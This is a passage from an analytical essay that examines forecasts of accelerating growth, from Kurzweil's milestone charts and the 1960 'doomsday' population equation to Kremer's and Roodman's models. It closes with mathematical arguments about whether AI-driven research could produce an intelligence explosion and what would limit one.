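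The writer Kevin Kelly made a similar criticism in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay for his website The Technium. Kelly sees the singularity as a mirage that moves along with us. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, agreed that an exponential "looks the same everywhere" and that the singularity is not a discrete event. But he argued that the same number of doublings can have different effects at different stages. When Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Some ten years later, the same eightfold growth, from 10 million nodes to 80 million, changed the world.

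This is a good reply, but it changes the argument. The second increase mattered more because tens of millions is large compared with the number of people who might use a network. A moment is then special because the curve crosses a threshold set by something outside it, and that threshold needs its own evidence. Kurzweil's main candidate is the human brain, which he estimates a computer would need 10¹⁶ calculations per second to match. His two dates come from comparing machines with minds, so his case for a turning point, much like Good's and Vinge's, depends on what happens when machines become as intelligent as people.

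### What a year of progress measures

Kurzweil measures the rate of progress by the rate of paradigm shifts, in which one basic technical approach replaces another. His standard example in 2005 was the World Wide Web, which took about a decade to go from its invention to use by a quarter of the population in advanced countries. If a typical shift took ten years in 2000, then the twentieth century, with its twenty years of progress at the 2000 rate, had two of them. That is a strangely low count for a century that produced aeroplanes, antibiotics, nuclear power, transistors and the internet. The twenty-first century would have more than 2,000 shifts, and by 2100 each would take less than four days.

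Ordinary people could not adopt a new technology every four days, and Kurzweil doesn't suppose that they could. He imagines scientists who are a million times more intelligent than today's, work a million times faster, and make a century of progress in an hour. His figure of 20,000 years of progress therefore depends on minds far beyond ours and can't be evidence that they will exist.

Other units give very different answers. Kurzweil holds that the power of information technology doubles about every year, while the rate of paradigm shifts doubles about every ten years. Over a century, information technology would double about 100 times, growing by a factor of about 10³⁰. The past could therefore be a thousandth of the future by one of his measures and a far smaller fraction by another. Neither ratio shows how much people's lives change, and computing power can grow enormously while other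 things stay much the same.

The early part of Kurzweil's forecast can be checked. He predicted that the years from 2000 to 2014 would match the progress of the whole twentieth century. By the smooth version of his rule, the period from 2000 to the end of 2026 should have produced about five and a half times as much progress as that century did. This might be plausible if progress is measured in calculations per dollar, but it is hard to believe of transport, housing, food or energy. The rule may describe information technology well, but it describes technology in general only if the fastest-growing part is taken to represent the whole.

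### How Modis built the milestone chart

Kurzweil's evidence that the acceleration goes back billions of years is a chart of major events. It plots the time from each event to the next against how long ago the event happened. On logarithmic scales, the points fall close to a straight line, from the two billion years between the origin of life and the first complex cells to the fourteen years between the personal computer and the Web. To show that the pattern doesn't depend on his own choice of events, Kurzweil redrew the chart using fifteen lists, including those of the Encyclopaedia Britannica, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan.

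Much of this data came from Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster who thinks the singularity is impossible. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) acknowledges that only twelve of the fifteen lists were independent. One came without dates, so Modis supplied them, and another consisted of his own guesses. Another was an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for a class. Only Sagan's list covered the whole period with dates. Modis grouped the lists' 302 events into 28 clusters, which he called canonical milestones.

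He then needed to know how much change each milestone had brought. He defined a milestone's importance as the change it introduced multiplied by the time until the next milestone, and assumed that all the milestones were equally important. It follows that

change = importance / time until the next milestone,

with the same importance every time. So nobody measured the change. It comes entirely from the spacing of the dates. The milestone that includes writing and the wheel is 4,907 years old on his list, and the next, which includes Greek democracy and the Buddha, is 2,437 years old. The gap is 2,470 years. Between the milestone for DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy and the one for the internet there are only 45 years. By the formula, DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy brought 55 times as much change as writing and the wheel. Anyone who doubts this has no further data to consult,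 because the only evidence for it is that the next entry on the list came sooner.

The dates are also uncertain. The domestication of fire is dated to 325,000 years ago in the 2012 list and to 700,000 years ago in the version Modis (2025) used in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*. For the later version, he wrote to more than 100 Nobel laureates and added 25 milestones from ChatGPT, which he checked and edited.

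### The chart is not exponential

Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, analysed the same series and found that Kurzweil had misdescribed it. Korotayev turned each interval into a rate by dividing one by the number of years until the next milestone. He then looked for the curve and the final date that fitted the rates best. The result was a hyperbola:

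milestones per year ≈ 2 / (2029 − year)

The formula gives one milestone per century around 1829, 200 years before the final date, and one per millennium around the year 29. An exponential fits the series much worse. Kurzweil printed a hyperbola a few pages after the chart to explain what a mathematical singularity is. Korotayev was puzzled that Kurzweil didn't notice it had the same shape as the curve in the chart.

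The difference between the hyperbola and Kurzweil's doubling rule matters for the 20,000-year figure. On the hyperbola, the rate of progress rose from one milestone every 64 years in 1900 to one every 14 or 15 years in 2000, which is between a fourfold and a fivefold increase. The chart therefore does not support the doubling rule, which requires a 1,024-fold increase over the same century.

Kurzweil's accelerating progress doesn't make earlier history minor, at least if one counts milestones. If the rate of milestones is 2 divided by the time remaining until 2029, each milestone uses up half of the time left. Korotayev's version of the list has 27 milestones up to 2000, and the formula allows only about 13 more by the day before the final date. The number of milestones after 2000 would reach 27 only in the last few seconds, and would then grow to infinity. Nobody, including Korotayev, thinks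 the formula holds that far.

Korotayev was sceptical of such lists until he analysed a second one. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov had compiled 20 "biospheric revolutions" without knowing of Modis's work. Modis had used none of Panov's 30 sources, most of which were Russian. The lists differ a good deal and hardly match between 400 million and 150,000 years ago. Yet Panov's list fits almost the same hyperbola, with a final date of 2027. The formula accounts for 99.9 percent of the variation in both cases. Korotayev takes this agreement as a sign of a real regularity in the evolution of complexity on Earth.

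Korotayev doesn't expect progress to explode at the end of the 2020s, however. He interprets the curve's final date as a sign of an inflection point, after which development slows down, and thinks the slowing has already begun. The world's population grew along a similar hyperbola until about 1970 and then left it, decades before that curve's final date.

### Do we just remember recent events better?

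A straight line on this kind of chart is less impressive than it looks. The interval between one event and the next can't be longer than the first event's age, so an event from 1,000 years ago must be followed by the next one on the list in less than 1,000 years. If a list includes a few events from each tenfold stretch of time (a few from the last 100 years, a few from the 900 before that, and so on), its points will therefore fall close to a straight line, whatever the events are. Over ten such stretches, even a carelessly chosen list would fit well.

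The journalist Kevin Drum extended Kurzweil's line to the present and found that the singularity also appeared to be happening now. Kelly added that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the chart in 1800 and concluded the same about his own time. Kurzweil called Drum's extension "utterly invalid" because one cannot extend a line along a logarithmic time axis. He added that the charts were meant only to show that there had been acceleration. He is right about the axis, but if the charts show only past acceleration, they can't be used to predict when anything will happen.

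In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber lists great events separated by intervals that keep halving. Counting back from 2040 in lifetimes of 80 years, he places modern humans' departure from Africa at 512 lifetimes, the start of agriculture at 128, and the Renaissance and the great voyages of exploration at 8. He advises readers to treat the list skeptically because he was born in 1963 and would like to see the final event, which might have led him to find patterns that suit his wishes.

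Schmidhuber also imagines a historian in 1525. Printing had reached Europe around 1444, Columbus reached America 48 years later, and the Reformation began about 24 years after that. If the intervals kept halving, history would converge around 1540. He suggests that people and societies may give equal space in memory to stretches of time that double in length as they go back. The period between two and four lifetimes ago would get as much space as the period between four and eight. Important events would then always seem to accelerate towards the present, which might explain why there have always been prophets who thought the end was near.

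This hypothesis explains Korotayev's result well. If people remember equally many events from each doubling of distance into the past, the intervals between remembered events shrink in proportion to their distance from the present. The rate of events then follows a hyperbola whose final date is about when the list was compiled. Panov and Modis both worked around 2000, and the fitted dates are less than thirty years later, on a scale of billions of years. Panov's own calculation gave 2004. The two men used different sources, but because they compiled their lists at about the same time, their agreement can't rule out that the timing affected the result. A better test would compare lists from different centuries, but Schmidhuber's historian of 1525 is only a thought experiment and doesn't supply one.

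Modis considered the same possibility about his own data after a woman told him that Facebook was as important as the internet and belonged on his list. He wondered whether people in a thousand years would know what either had been. He later replied that the most important milestones should survive the passage of time. He added that his forecasts depend mostly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, a period too short for anyone to have forgotten a major one. But the objection is also that people overrate recent events, and relying on the most recent milestones makes a forecast more vulnerable to that error.

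Memory can't explain all of the acceleration, because archaeologists have physical evidence of early technology. The stone tools they dig up show that some types stayed in use for hundreds of thousands of years with little change. No technology has stayed the same for nearly that long since the invention of writing. Technological change has certainly sped up, but the milestone lists can't establish how regular the acceleration was or where it leads. That requires measured quantities, such as population and output.

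### Modis's S-curves

Modis's main objection to Kurzweil, in *There Will Be No Singularity* (2011), is that every exponential in a real growth process is part of a logistic curve, the simplest kind of S-curve, and so levels off at a ceiling. In logistic growth, the rate is proportional both to the growth already achieved and to the growth that remains. Rabbits in a fenced field multiply exponentially at first, because there is plenty of grass, and then more and more slowly as they approach the number the field can feed.

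Early on, nobody can tell a logistic curve from an exponential. Modis calculates that when the logistic process reaches 13 percent of its ceiling, the two differ by 15 percent, a gap he considers clearly visible. He also argues that a process below about 10 percent of its ceiling is too young to affect society seriously, although his examples go as low as 7 percent. If Kurzweil's knee is the moment when a trend starts to have serious effects, then the ceiling is only about 7 to 14 times the level at the knee. The past would then be a small but far from negligible part of the whole.

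The first half of this reasoning is sound, and it counts against both Kurzweil and Modis. If the curves look alike below 13 percent, we can't tell from data that fit an exponential well whether the ceiling is ten or a billion times higher. Modis gets his low ceiling from the claim that young processes have little effect. That is a rule of thumb about seedlings and products, but a technology can change society long before it nears its limit.

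Kurzweil grants that exponential trends "do reach an asymptote", a level that they approach but never pass. He says this in a passage reprinted on the web page *Responses to contrarianism in AI*, where he answers what he calls the "criticism from Malthus", that growth must run out of resources. According to Modis, Kurzweil thinks growth will level off so long after the Singularity that it hardly matters. When a single technology levels off, Kurzweil expects another to continue the growth. Modis answers that a series of small S-curves adds up to a large one, which levels off too. They agree about the shape of the curve and disagree only about its height, which neither can determine from growth so far.

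Modis's forecast of internet use shows how hard it is to estimate a ceiling. In the 2012 chapter he announced "the end of the Internet rush". He wrote that use had reached its ceiling in the United States, at 72 percent of the population, and should not rise much above 67 percent in the European Union. In the rest of the world, he expected it to grow from 18 to 33 percent in ten years. Today more than nine in ten people in the United States and the European Union use the internet, and the International Telecommunication Union estimates that about two-thirds of the world's population did in 2024. Modis did expect a new wave of growth, but only after about a decade of slow growth. Instead, smartphones brought billions of people online without that pause, much as Kurzweil's stacked curves would suggest.

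Modis's forecasts from the milestones have a mixed record. In 2012, he fitted both a logistic and an exponential curve to the change per milestone. The exponential curve put the next milestones in 2009 and 2015, then one every six days by 2022 and infinite change within a year after that. The logistic curve put them in 2033 and 2078. It also put the peak of change in the mid-1990s, which would mean about half of all the change there will ever be had already happened. Modis now counts the emergence of AI in 2023 as the next milestone, ten years earlier than his logistic forecast and fourteen years later than his exponential one. His new curve peaks at about the present and puts the following milestone around 2050. Under his formula, nobody can calculate how much change AI has brought until that milestone arrives.

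## Has growth really been speeding up towards a date?

Coal use and population are easier to measure than milestones. The American historian Henry Adams wanted history to have laws like those of physics, so he needed something to measure, and he started with coal. In *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), a chapter of his autobiography, he estimated that the power the world got from coal had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. Part of the increase came from better engines, which got three or four times as much power from a ton of coal in 1900 as in 1840. Adams checked the rate against ships. Halving the 30,000 horsepower of a 1905 ocean steamer every ten years gives 234 horsepower for 1835, which he thought accurate enough.

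Adams saw no reason why the acceleration should stop. He expected every American alive in 2000 to control unlimited power and to find the nineteenth century as childlike as the fourth. Almost ninety years before Vinge's essay, he already saw "few lessons in the past that would be useful in the future".

Henry Adams tried to date the end of the process in a 1909 essay, printed in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*. He divided history into phases, by analogy with ice, water and steam, and supposed that each phase's length in years is the square root of the previous one's. The mechanical phase had run for 300 years, from 1600 to 1900. An electric phase would then take about seventeen and a half years, and an "ethereal" phase about four, which would bring thought to the limit of its possibilities in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted until 2000 instead, the end would come around 2025.

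Adams also gave each phase a speed equal to the square of the previous phase's speed. If the long religious phase before 1600 had a speed of 36, the mechanical phase had a speed of 1,296 and the next would have a speed of about 1.7 million, which is practically a vertical line on his graph. Fisher and Severini link this line to 2025, but Adams meant it to describe the twentieth century, and 2025 was only the later of his two dates for the end.

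The square-root rule can't be a law, because its answer depends on the unit of time. The square root of 300 is about 17, which gives seventeen years, but 300 years is also 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, which gives 60 months, or five years. The doubling of coal power was really observed, but it didn't last. The world now mines roughly twelve times as much coal as in 1900, whereas twelve more doublings would have multiplied coal power by 4,096. Better engines account for only a small part of the difference.

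### The doomsday equation

A much more careful forecast appeared in the journal *Science* on 4 November 1960. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, began with the usual equation for a growing population,

dN/dt = aN

where N is the number of people and a is the birth rate minus the death rate. If a is constant, growth is exponential. Biologists often assume that a falls as N rises, which gives an S-curve like that of Modis's rabbits.

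Von Foerster and his colleagues, who worked in a department of electrical engineering, thought that people might be different because they communicate. Animals that can't communicate well have to compete with one another. People can form coalitions, and as these grow, humanity comes to resemble a single player in a game against nature. A larger coalition protects its members better and improves their living conditions, so a should rise with N. The simplest rule of this kind is

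a = a₀ × N^(1/k)

where a₀ and k are constants to be found from the data. It leads to a population of

N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

which becomes infinite in the year t₀.

To test this, they searched for estimates of the world's population since the time of Christ and found 24, in sources such as encyclopaedias, almanacs and United Nations bulletins. They left out any that seemed to be copied from another. The best fit was

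N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

with a typical error of about 7 percent. Since the exponent is so close to 1, the population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left. Each doubling takes about half of the remaining time, as in the hyperbolic column of the table in the first section.

The decimal .87 falls in mid-November, which gave the paper its full title, "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, notes that the exact day was a joke, as 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The stated margin of error was five and a half years either way.

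The argument behind the joke was serious. Optimists of the time thought technology would always feed the growing population, and pessimists disagreed. Because the formula fitted so well through several technological revolutions, von Foerster and his colleagues sided with the optimists about food. They wrote that technology had kept up for more than a hundred generations and would do so for at least three more. Our great-great-grandchildren would "be squeezed to death" rather than starve. To prevent this, people would have to limit births themselves, and the paper proposed a control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", that would bring the average family down to just over two children.

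The paper also claimed that past rulers could have predicted the date using the formula and the population figures of their day: Charlemagne to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. If so, population figures had implied the same date, with growing precision, for more than a millennium.

That year has almost ended, and about 8.3 billion people are alive. The margin of error runs until 2032, but even with the final date moved to then, the formula would put today's population above 30 billion.

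### More people, more ideas, more people

The rule that growth rises with population was a guess in 1960. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, derived it from economics. The main idea is that an invention costs the same to develop however many people use it. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, twice as many people will produce twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them. The derivation takes four steps.

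1. Total output is A × p^α, where A is the level of technology, p is the population, and α is between 0 and 1. The amount of land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less than the last, and output per person falls as the population grows.
2. As Thomas Malthus argued, population grows whenever people have more than they need to maintain their numbers, and shrinks when they have less. Income per person therefore always returns to the same level, and better technology produces more people instead of richer ones. In symbols, p is proportional to A^(1/(1−α)).
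3. Because inventors are a fixed share of the population, the growth rate of technology is g × p, where g measures how inventive each person is.
4. By step 2, population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology, in percentage terms. The growth rate of population is therefore g/(1−α) × p.

So a population twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate. If α is two-thirds, a 10 percent improvement in technology supports 33 percent more people, and the larger population then invents faster. This is hyperbolic growth again, and Kremer notes in a footnote that it would produce an infinite population in finite time.

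Kremer compared the prediction with population estimates going back to one million BC, when there were perhaps 125,000 people. Population growth averaged less than 0.00073 percent a year between 200,000 and 10,000 BC, 0.037 percent from then until the year 1, and 0.073 percent from the year 1 to 1600. By the 1960s it was 2 percent. Population size predicted the growth rate in all four historical datasets Kremer tried.

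However, other things that increased over time might explain the same pattern. Kremer therefore looked for populations that had developed separately. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice sheets raised the sea, which flooded the land bridges between several regions and nearly ended contact among them. If all the regions started with similar technology and population density, the largest had the most people and should have progressed fastest. Kremer compared the regions as they were around 1500, just after Columbus reconnected the two largest.

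| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018 to 0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 0.001 | 0 |

Technology followed the same order. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australians were hunter-gatherers. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and could no longer make the bone tools their ancestors had used. The last people on Flinders Island, near Tasmania, died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If technology were unrelated to initial population, the chance of the four inhabited regions falling in this order would be 1 in 24.

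This evidence is ingenious, but there is little of it. A larger landmass also has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, which could produce the same ranking even if population had no effect on ideas. The numbers also fit less well than the ranking. When Kremer set the model to match the Old World, it gave the Americas 0.056 people per square kilometre, about a sixth of the estimate in the table. Tasmania may have been as densely populated as mainland Australia, which Kremer attributes to Australia's deserts.

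### When the pattern ended

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) reports that the world's population growth rate peaked at 2.1 percent in 1968 and has since fallen by half. The table shows how this slowdown affected the accuracy of the 1960 formula. The estimates up to 1990 are the ones Kremer used, and the later figures come from modern international statistics.

| Year | Population by the 1960 formula | Estimated population |
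|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 million | 170 million |
| 1000 | 190 million | 265 million |
| 1500 | 360 million | 425 million |
| 1800 | 830 million | 900 million |
| 1900 | 1.5 billion | 1.6 billion |
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2010 | 10.9 billion | 7.0 billion |
| 2023 | 47 billion | 8.1 billion |

In 1990, thirty years after the paper, the world's population was still above the formula's prediction, and it did not fall below it until the mid-1990s. The growth rate was an earlier sign that the formula was failing. The formula predicted that the rate would keep rising, to 3.7 percent a year by 2000, but the actual rate that year was about 1.3 percent.

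The writer Scott Alexander put the turning point earlier still in his 2019 essay "1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled". He argued that humanity had been heading for a singularity for thousands of years, because larger populations produced more technology and more technology supported larger populations. Around 1960, the second half of this loop failed. People became richer without having more children, and growth stopped accelerating. The date is a little early for population, which grew faster than the formula required throughout the 1960s, but Alexander is right about which half of the loop failed.

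In the early 1960s women had about five children each on average. They now have about 2.2, almost exactly the number that von Foerster and his colleagues recommended. China enforced small families for decades, but in most countries fertility fell without compulsion or anything like a peoplo-stat.

Kremer's fuller model explains why the acceleration itself might eventually slow population growth. A population can't adjust instantly to better technology, because children take time to be born and grow up. This delay hardly matters while technology improves slowly, but once it improves quickly, births can't keep up and income per person rises. If people above a certain income choose to have fewer children, as the evidence suggests, population growth then slows. The explanation is plausible, though Kremer developed it after the slowdown had begun. Even then, his main statistical test showed little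 evidence of a break in 1970.

### One hyperbola or two?

Yakovenko reanalysed population estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023 by plotting one divided by the population. If growth is hyperbolic, meaning that population equals a constant divided by the years left until some final date, the plot is a straight line that falls to zero on that date. This makes it easy to recognise hyperbolic growth and to see when the data depart from it.

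From 10,000 to about 3000 BCE, the world's population grew roughly exponentially, doubling about every 1,900 years. If that had continued, only 0.2 billion people would be alive today. Growth then gradually became faster than exponential, following a curve that would reach infinity in 3130. Around 1700 it switched to a much steeper hyperbola, a change Yakovenko attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. This second curve would reach infinity in 2030, close to the date calculated in 1960. It fits the data well for three centuries, but since 2000 the population has been clearly below it.

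This undermines the claim about Charlemagne and Elizabeth I. If Yakovenko's curves are right, a forecaster in 1690 with perfect population figures would have extrapolated to 3130, missing 2026 by more than a thousand years. The single smooth approach to 2026 appears only when someone in the twentieth century draws one curve through both stages.

Yakovenko then makes a forecast of the same kind. He replaces the infinite value in 2030 with a peak of 8.23 billion people, after which the curve falls as steeply as it rose, to 5.82 billion in 2062. The United Nations estimates that the population has already passed 8.23 billion and expects it to peak in the mid-2080s. Yakovenko's fall would average 75 million people a year for 32 years. That is more than now die each year from all causes, so it would take a catastrophe or a near end to births. The downward half of the curve comes from a mathematical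 method for avoiding an infinity and doesn't account for how long people live or when they have children.

### Smooth acceleration or a few jumps?

Population growth stopped speeding up, but population may have been only a stand-in for the size of the economy, which affects how much people can invent. Roodman therefore studied gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. In his model, growth can speed up as the economy gets larger, and random shocks can cause setbacks like the Black Death. Each run of the model gives a different history. In one of the first twenty runs, the economy exploded by 3000 BCE, while in others it still had not exploded by 5000 CE.

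Real history stayed near the middle of the simulated range. Roodman had hoped that adding chance would make infinite output possible but not inevitable. Instead, in the fitted model starting from 2019, the chance that output would never become infinite was one in 10⁶⁹. The median date for infinite output was 2047, give or take 16 years.

Roodman called this an "impossible future" and did not offer it as a literal prediction. The world economy has not followed the curve since. To stay on it, output would have to grow by about 11 percent a year from 2019 to 2037, but it has grown by about 3 percent a year.

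Roodman also tested the model on each period in turn, using only earlier data. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 percent of the simulations that started from 1700, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also surprisingly high. All four figures since 1990 were low. If the model were right, its errors should not fall in the same direction several times in a row. Roodman concluded that nineteenth-century growth probably did break with the past, and that his model could not fully allow for a change so large and sudden.

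The researcher Ben Garfinkel made a more basic objection in 2020, arguing that the early data are too poor to tell a smooth acceleration from a few separate jumps, such as the spread of farming and the Industrial Revolution, with fairly steady growth in between. Hanson's growth modes are a model of the second kind. Both histories include slow growth long ago and fast growth recently. They differ in whether growth was speeding up during the long stretches between the jumps, for which the evidence is worst.

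Population estimates for the year 1 in Kremer's sources range from 133 million to 300 million. The first two figures in Roodman's series are 5,000 years apart, so a sudden jump between them would look the same as a gradual rise. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose atlas supplies many of the early figures, joked that they had not often pulled their numbers out of the sky.

The datasets are also less independent than they look. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a research note for *What We Owe the Future*, a book on the long-term future, traces their sources. The economist Angus Maddison's widely used figures draw heavily on McEvedy and Jones for the years before 1500. Another economist, Brad De Long, took his early population figures from Kremer, who had also used McEvedy and Jones. In notes on the Equitable Growth website, De Long warns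 that agreement between population estimates does not make them correct.

Early output figures add very little to this. Roodman's series begins with 4 million people multiplied by a bare subsistence income of 400 dollars each. According to Hanson (2000), De Long estimated earlier incomes from population growth, using a pattern from about 1850 to 1950 in which population growth rose in step with income per person. A series built this way will accelerate whenever the population figures do, so it can't confirm them.

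Even taken at face value, Kremer's figures are far from smooth. Between 1000 and 200 BC, population grew by about 0.14 percent a year, from 50 million to 150 million. Population was larger throughout the first thousand years AD but grew only a third as fast. Kremer would attribute this to shocks such as the decline of Rome, and the trend does reappear over long enough periods. But with only a few thousand years of usable data, a theory that allows a thousand-year exception is hard to distinguish from a theory that growth comes in jumps.

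Garfinkel's objection seems right about the shape of the curve before about 1500, but it doesn't cast doubt on the acceleration itself. Allowing for any plausible error in the ancient figures, growth was still slower in the Stone Age than in the twentieth century, since even 0.1 percent a year would have multiplied the population more than 20,000 times in ten thousand years. However, the data can't support a formula precise enough to yield a date.

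The records of recent growth are much better, and they show no general acceleration. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, points out that income per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for 150 years, although world output accelerated over the last 10,000 years. His explanation of both facts is close to Kremer's. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Davidson adds that new ideas probably get harder to find, so an economy needs a growing number of people looking for them just to keep growing at a steady rate. Growth can accelerate while higher output also produces more people, but the acceleration should stop once it no longer does, which would explain the steady growth since about 1880.

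### A good fit and a bad forecast

The 1960 formula fitted nearly two thousand years of data and went badly wrong within forty years. It was certain to fail at some point, since no population can be infinite, but the fit did not show when. The margin of five and a half years measured the scatter of the estimates around the curve. Neither that margin nor Roodman's one in 10⁶⁹ included the chance that the curve would stop applying, so both figures greatly understate the uncertainty if read as statements about the world.

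The past was a useful guide for forecasters who used it differently. In 1958 the United Nations projected a population of about 6.3 billion for 2000, within a few percent of the true figure. Its demographers considered births and deaths separately, and they had a good deal of history to learn from. French families had begun to shrink before 1800, and much of Europe had followed by the early twentieth century. Demographers already called this pattern, in which death rates fall first and birth rates later, the demographic transition. Von Foerster and his colleagues used the total for the whole world, which hid the countries where the change had already happened.

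So the past did not fail as a guide here in the sense defined at the start, since people who knew more history could forecast better than people who knew less. Forecasts went wrong when people treated a long trend as a law and paid little attention to what produced it. Commenters discussing *Modeling the Human Trajectory* on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that to stop working at some point is "the natural fate of models of early growth of anything". That is a sensible attitude to a curve, but it leaves out the mechanism behind the growth, which may outlast the conditions that once made it work. If Kremer's account is right, growth accelerated because output produced more inventors, and it could accelerate again if there were another way to turn output into inventors. By October 2026, a month before the supposed doomsday, *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026)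 said that hyperbolic growth was back, "this time as a hypothesis about software".

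## Could AI restart the acceleration, and would it look like a break?

World growth stopped accelerating when richer people began to have fewer children, so that higher output no longer produced more inventors. AI could restore that link. A company with a program able to do research can run more copies of it by buying more chips or by making the program more efficient. Either way, higher output produces more researchers, who raise output further, as in Kremer's model, but without the twenty-five-year wait for new researchers to grow up.

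Ord shows how this changes the standard equation for research. Economists often write the rate at which technology improves as

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

where A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each one. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work, since twice as many researchers usually make less than twice as many discoveries. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If L stays fixed, the growth rate falls as A rises.

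Now let A be the efficiency of AI researchers and C the computing power they run on. The number of researchers is then C × A, and if C stays fixed, the equation becomes dA/dt = kAʳ, with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is faster than exponential when λ is larger than β, that is, when the extra researchers more than make up for the growing difficulty of ideas.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with published estimates for AI software, 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, which make r about 1.39. (The first figure is high, as economists usually assume that λ is at most 1.) If the software's quality initially doubles every four and a half months, the formula reaches infinity in less than seventeen months. Ideas seem to get harder to find much faster in technology in general than in software. For technology in general, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, use ¾ for λ and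 2.4 for β. The same sum gives an r of −0.65, and growth keeps slowing. The case for a new hyperbola therefore rests on software, and showing that better software would transform the world takes a further argument.

### Faster than exponential, with and without a last date

A rule of growth has a last date only if the climb to infinity takes a finite time. If f(A) is the rate of improvement at level A, the climb from a starting level A₀ takes

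t* = ∫ dA/f(A), added up from A₀ to infinity.

The table works this out for five rules. Each starts from A = 10, with natural logarithms and time in arbitrary units.

| Rate of improvement | Time to reach a million | Time to reach 10¹⁰⁰ | Time to reach infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| √A | about 1,990 | about 2 × 10⁵⁰ | no date |
| A (exponential) | 11.5 | 228 | no date |
| A log A | 1.8 | 4.6 | no date |
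| A (log A)² | 0.362 | 0.430 | 0.434 |
| A² (hyperbolic) | 0.099999 | just under 0.1 | 0.1 |

Multiplying the growth rate A log A by another log A is enough to make A infinite at a finite date. Ord thinks A log A could describe AI research if researchers learn a little from one another, so that each one's productivity rises with the logarithm of their total number. He later found that Kurzweil had preferred the same rule, partly because it avoids "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world".

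When growth is continuous, only a narrow range of rules behaves like A log A. Ord's main result is that such growth becomes the normal case once we account for AI improving in rounds. A person or program has to design, train and test each new system before it can help with the next. Take the rule f(A) = A², starting from 1, with time in years. If improvement is continuous, A is infinite after one year. If each year's gain arrives only at the end of the year, A is 2 after one year, then 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442, growing extremely fast but always remaining finite.

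To reach infinity by some date, a process must complete infinitely many rounds before then. The time needed for one round, which Ord calls the generation time, must therefore shrink towards zero fast enough to keep the total time finite. Suppose the first round takes twelve months. If each later round takes half as long as the one before, all of them finish within two years. If each round instead takes twelve months divided by its number (twelve, six, four, three and so on), the total time grows without limit. After ten years the developers would have completed some 12,000 rounds and would be finishing a new one about every forty minutes, but there would be no date by which they had finished them all.

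The size of each improvement matters much less. Ord proves that capability reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the improvements add up to an infinite one. For example, if generation n takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds 1/n to capability, then capability reaches infinity in about a hundred years. One year before that date, capability has risen by only about 461 units, but the developers have completed 10²⁰⁰ generations, and each new one takes far less time than light takes to cross an atomic nucleus.

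No real process could run that fast. Human generations also have a minimum length, so population could not have followed the 1960 hyperbola all the way to its predicted date, however many children families wanted.

### What would stop an intelligence explosion

Ord thinks it very unlikely that developers can bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops in AI research, such as rewriting the software that surrounds a model, take seconds. Developing a better training method takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print chips takes decades. The quick loops change only a small part of the system, so they should soon run out of improvements if the rest stays the same.

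He therefore finds it plausible that capability will go through four phases. It first grows exponentially at the speed of human research. As AI does more of the work, rounds get shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth settles into a new, much steeper exponential. Finally, it levels off, as Modis's rabbit population does.

AI could stop improving well short of perfect intelligence. Silicon chips may never come near the physical limits of computing, and today's neural networks may use them inefficiently. Training data lacks much of what people know but never write down. A weakness in the system that began the improvement could also stall it early. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments and could not predict some chaotic systems.

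Whether A becomes infinite also depends on what it measures. If a system stops making mistakes, the average time it works between mistakes becomes infinite, but the share of tasks it gets right only reaches 100 percent. Ord compares this with the infinity at the edge of a black hole in Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 solution of Einstein's equations. Physicists took decades to recognise that this infinity was a product of the coordinates. Some measures of AI could pass through a singularity of this kind without anything dramatic happening.

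Measuring growth as it happens can't establish which kind it is. If capability grows by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, it is growing faster than exponentially. But if that pattern continues, capability follows roughly e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which stays finite at every date. Ord suggests that AI companies might have to report their generation times, which would be more informative. He also points out that AI could cause trouble without a mathematical singularity. If it only made research ten times faster, without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade's progress.

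### A century of progress in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse forecast roughly that speed. They think the decade beginning soon after AI matches human researchers will probably bring at least as much technological progress as a century would otherwise have brought. In March 2025 they thought it fairly likely that AI would reach that level within years.

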